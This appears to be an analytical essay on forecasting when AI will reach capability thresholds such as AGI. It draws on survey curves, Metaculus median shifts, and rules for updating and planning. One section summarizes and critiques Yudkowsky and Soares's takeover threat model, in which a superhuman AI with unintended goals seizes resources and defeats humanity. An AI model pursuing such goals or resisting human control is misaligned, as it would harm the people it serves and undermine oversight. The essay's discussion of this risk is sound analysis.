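The trend supports a fairly confident forecast about performance on self-contained, automatically scored software tasks. Even at the slowest rate in the first table, with one extra doubling to allow for error in the starting level, models would reach a 167-hour horizon on these tasks by the autumn of 2028, unless long tasks turn out to be unusually difficult or there is a lasting pause. To forecast that a company could hand over a month of ordinary research work by then, we must also assume that success on tidy tasks carries over to untidy ones at a known rate. The only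 public record that bears on this assumption covers a few months at a couple of companies.

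## How should a crossing forecast be stated and revised?

A forecast of a crossing should give the probability that it has happened by each date. This is the distribution function of the first-passage time,

$$F(t) = P(T \le t),$$

drawn as a curve. The curve never falls, and it levels off at $P(T<\infty)$, the probability of a crossing at any time. The gap between that level and 100 percent is the chance of no crossing. It deserves a separate figure because a longer record of the trend may say little about it.

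A forecast of whether the process will eventually cross the threshold gives only the final level of the cumulative probability curve, and a median gives only the date when the curve passes 50 percent. In the running example, the median is about year 33 whether the drift is known to be 0.25 doublings a year or is estimated at 0.25 ± 0.25 from a 16-year record, but only the estimate leaves a chance of never crossing. If the chance of never crossing is above one half, there is no median.

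The curve also depends on where the threshold is. Burtsev's model of AI self-improvement defines separate crossing times for AGI (artificial general intelligence) and superintelligence. On a scale where today's AI is at 0 and the limit of the current research approach is at 1, Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, and calls both values illustrative. Forecasters who disagree about the threshold can likewise publish one curve for each definition.

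### An expert panel's curve

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives almost enough numbers to draw such a curve. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent. It then asked when this would happen, if it did. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, also said 80 percent and gave a median year of 2047.

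Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80 percent gives a rough curve for all outcomes.

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The combined curve is rough because each number is a median over many people, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Still, it passes 50 percent in about 2057. Reporting only that "experts expect AGI by 2050" drops the condition and makes the date about seven years earlier.

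The remaining 20 percent covers the chance that AGI arrives after 2100, never arrives, or arrives but most panelists refuse to call it AGI. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post instead describes the target as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher threshold.

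Medians also hide how much the experts disagree. A combined forecast of a 40 percent chance by 2050 could come from a panel whose members all say 40 percent, or from one split between people who are nearly sure and people who think it very unlikely. To show this disagreement, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends drawing a shaded band around the combined curve that contains the middle half of the individual experts' curves.

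Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 soon, but forecasts for nearer thresholds can show within months whether a forecaster's estimate of the drift is good. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best 80 percent time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly the level the experts had expected more than seven months later. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, and it should now be earlier unless they regard Mythos as a one-off jump.

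### Revising a forecast after a wait

If the quantity has not yet crossed and the forecaster knows the drift, the revised forecast depends only on the present level. A quantity that is still 10 doublings below the threshold after 16 years has the same distribution of remaining waiting times as at the start, so every date on the curve becomes 16 years later.

If the drift is uncertain, those 16 years are also new evidence about it. The forecaster with the 16-year record, in which the quantity rose by 4 doublings, now has 32 years of data. The table shows the revised forecast if the quantity rises by another 4 doublings over the second 16 years, as expected, or ends that period where it started.

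| | Estimated drift | Median | 80 percent date | Never crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 ± 0.25 | year 33 | year 136 | 12% |
| After 16 years, up 4 doublings | 0.25 ± 0.18 | year 34 | year 63 | 4% |
| After 16 years, no change | 0.125 ± 0.18 | year 73 | about year 615 | 17% |

If the drift were known, the disappointing 16 years would move the median crossing date to year 49. Here the drift is estimated, and the median moves to year 73 because the quantity has farther to go than expected and also seems to be moving more slowly. The drift estimate is more precise than before in both cases, but the crossing date is less certain in the disappointing case.

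The AI Futures Project described the same asymmetry when a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecast for an automated coder. Its forecasters expected the uncertainty to shrink on average, but said they might become less confident if the date appeared further away, because the uncertainty would spread over more years. Besides the shape of the distribution, they cited slower growth in compute and human labour in later years, which makes each remaining step take longer.

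Often the forecaster can't measure the distance to the threshold and knows only that the crossing has not happened. After $s$ years of waiting, the probability of waiting beyond a later date $t$ is

$$P(T>t \mid T>s) = \frac{1-F(t)}{1-F(s)}.$$

When the crossing is certain but the drift could be close to zero, the probability of no crossing by time $t$ falls as $1/t$. If there has been no crossing by time $s$, the probability that there will still be none by a later time $t$ is therefore $s/t$. This equals one half at $t = 2s$, so the median is year 100 after 50 years of waiting and year 200 after 100 years. Each year of waiting moves the median two years later, compared with one year later for an event that has the same chance every year and no change for an event with a fixed date.

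The next table applies the general formula to the slow drift. The third column includes only histories that eventually cross.

| Not crossed by | Median, known drift of 0.25 | Median, drift of 0.25 ± 0.25 | Chance of never crossing, uncertain drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | year 33 | year 29 | 12% |
| Year 50 | year 67 | year 93 | 33% |
| Year 100 | year 117 | year 188 | 51% |
| Year 200 | year 219 | year 384 | 69% |

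The doubling rule is a good approximation from about year 50, but it assumes that a crossing will happen. By year 100 the forecaster should think it slightly more likely than not that there will be no crossing, so the full forecast no longer has a median. The rule also depends on the start date, which is clear in the running example but debatable for something like AGI.

A predicted crossing date that keeps receding need not be a mistake. Forecasters make a mistake when they can predict which way, on average, they will revise the probability of a crossing by a fixed date. A forecaster who gives a 40 percent chance of a crossing by 2050 should expect that figure to stay at 40 percent on average. It will rise to 100 percent if the crossing happens by then, and it will probably fall a little with each year that passes without one. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* applies the same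 principle to other people's forecasts. If it gives its author a sense of how he will soon revise his own forecast, he takes that as a reason to revise it now.

### A date that receded and then came back

Well over a thousand people have answered *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. The median forecast date moved as follows.

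| Date of the forecast | Median | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | December 2026 | 24 months |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months |

For a year and a half, the median forecast for weakly general AI stayed about two years away. The forecast date moved later over that time, but by less than it should have given only that AI of this kind had not yet arrived. In December 2024, Metaculus showed a 25 percent chance of an arrival before 10 September 2025. Once that date had passed, forecasters should have removed that quarter and scaled up the rest. The new median would then be the date at which the old curve reached 62.5 percent, around the start of 2028. At the end of August 2025, the Metaculus median was still April 2027. The doubling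 rule gives a similar result over the whole period. A median wait of 24 months should have grown to 42 after another 18 months without a crossing, but it was still 24.

Encouraging news about AI may have offset the effect of waiting, and some people may not have updated their forecasts. On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile on Metaculus was 23 September 2026, so the crowd still gave a quarter of its probability to dates that had passed. Some forecasters may have believed that such a system already existed and the question had not yet been settled, but others had probably just left old forecasts in place.

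The slippage may instead come from the wording of the question, which requires a system to pass four tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the hardest is a conversation test equivalent to one for a discontinued prize, because it is the only test in which people actively try to expose the machine. If nobody organizes a suitable contest, the date can move later even while AI improves as fast as expected. This could explain the slippage if forecasters gradually came to doubt that anyone would run the test.

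Metaculus also asks when a stronger "general AI system" will arrive. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the weak date slipped by eight months, but the strong date moved about four months earlier, from June to February 2033. A general loss of faith in AI progress should have delayed both, so the strong date helps to rule that explanation out. It is consistent with the weak date slipping either because time passed without weak AI arriving or because forecasters doubted the wording of the weak question. Forecasters had put little probability on strong AI before mid-2026, so there was little to remove when it didn't arrive, and doubts about one test need not affect the other question. I don't think these dates can separate the two explanations.

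Neither explains the reversal after June 2026, when the weak date came forward by almost ten months. The absence of a crossing can only push dates later, so forecasters must have responded to something else, or the group must have changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that an average can move without anyone changing their mind. But it also follows individuals, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, which makes a real change of opinion more likely.

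### Predicting the outcome but not the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that it is easier to predict what superhuman AI would do to humanity than when someone will build it. They compare this to an ice cube in hot water, which will predictably melt even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. They predict that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. In their account, developers train AIs without understanding what goals the training produces, so a superhuman AI would have goals that nobody intended. It would pursue them with resources that people need to live, and people would lose the resulting conflict.

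This claim is conditional on someone building superhuman AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not say is certain to happen. They want governments to prevent it by international agreement, which would be an interruption in the sense used earlier. In their argument, the growth of AI capability is the drift, and the threshold is the point at which people could no longer stop an AI that tried to take over. Their conclusion also requires the AI's goals to be incompatible with human survival on almost every path to that threshold. This second premise corresponds to the direction of heat flow in the example of the ice.

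In their 2025 reviews of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill and the editor Clara Collier doubt the second premise, objecting that the argument relies on a sudden jump from AIs too weak to be dangerous to one that nobody can stop. If capability rises gradually, developers can study each generation, correct its faults and use it to help control the next. People would keep pulling the AI's goals back towards what they intended throughout the approach to the threshold.

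Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow progress does not remove the problem, because at some point there will be a first AI that could take over if it tried. Methods tested only on weaker AIs will have to work on that one at the first attempt. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve after launch.

This is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't show that failure is nearly certain, since many space probes work. It is easy to predict that ice will melt because people have watched heat flow from warm things to cold ones countless times, whereas nobody has observed the crossing that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. They are right that someone can be confident of an outcome without knowing its date. But confidence in this outcome has to come from evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals, and that evidence is still disputed.

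### Planning from the early end of the curve

Anyone who has to be ready before a crossing should plan from an early date on the curve. If preparation takes $L$ years and the acceptable chance of being late is 5 percent, it must start no later than

$$t_{0.05} - L,$$

where $t_{0.05}$ is the date by which the probability of a crossing reaches 5 percent. For the drift of 0.25 ± 0.25, that date is year 10. A preparation that takes eight years must therefore start by year 2. Someone who aimed to be ready at the median would start in year 25 and be late half the time.

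The right percentage depends on the costs. Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs $c$, and each year of being late costs $k$. Postponing readiness by a year saves $c$ if the crossing is still to come and costs $k$ if it has already happened. The two balance at the date $r$ for which

$$F(r) = \frac{c}{c+k}.$$

The median is the right target date only when a year of lateness is as bad as a year of early readiness. If a year of lateness is 19 times as bad, the target is the date by which there is a 5 percent chance of crossing. Any chance that the threshold is never crossed lowers the cumulative probability of crossing, which justifies a later start.

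By the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, a government that needs ten years to prepare for AGI and starts in 2029 would be ready in 2039, with about a 20 percent chance of being too late. If it took the median year of 2050 as its deadline and started in 2040, the chance would be about 40 percent. To lower that chance to 5 percent, the government would have to start before 2029, but the published quartiles don't show how much earlier.

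Early dates are also less sensitive to the probability of a very slow drift, which is the hardest part of the forecast to estimate. In the slow example, uncertainty about the drift moves the 5 percent date by only three years, from year 13 to year 10, but leaves no 95 percent date. However, early dates still depend on the volatility, the measured distance to the threshold and whether growth might speed up, and an error in any of these can remove most of a short preparation time.

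Sarma and colleagues are more sceptical of planning from probabilities. They note that almost no AGI forecasts have resolved, so there is little to check their accuracy against. They advise governments to plan for scenarios that are plausible and consequential, as defence planners do, without first agreeing on the odds. This is sensible when models disagree about when the probability of a crossing reaches 5 percent, but planners still have to decide the earliest plausible date for a scenario, which amounts to choosing an early quantile.

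Sarma and colleagues also recommend setting triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. A trigger can save money by delaying preparation until it is more likely to be needed, but this works only if the trigger usually leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose planners in the running example, knowing that the drift is 0.25, wait until the quantity is halfway to the threshold. The expected remaining wait is then 20 years, but there is a 5 percent chance the crossing comes within 4.3 years. Preparations that take three years can wait for this trigger, but those that take eight years have to start before it.
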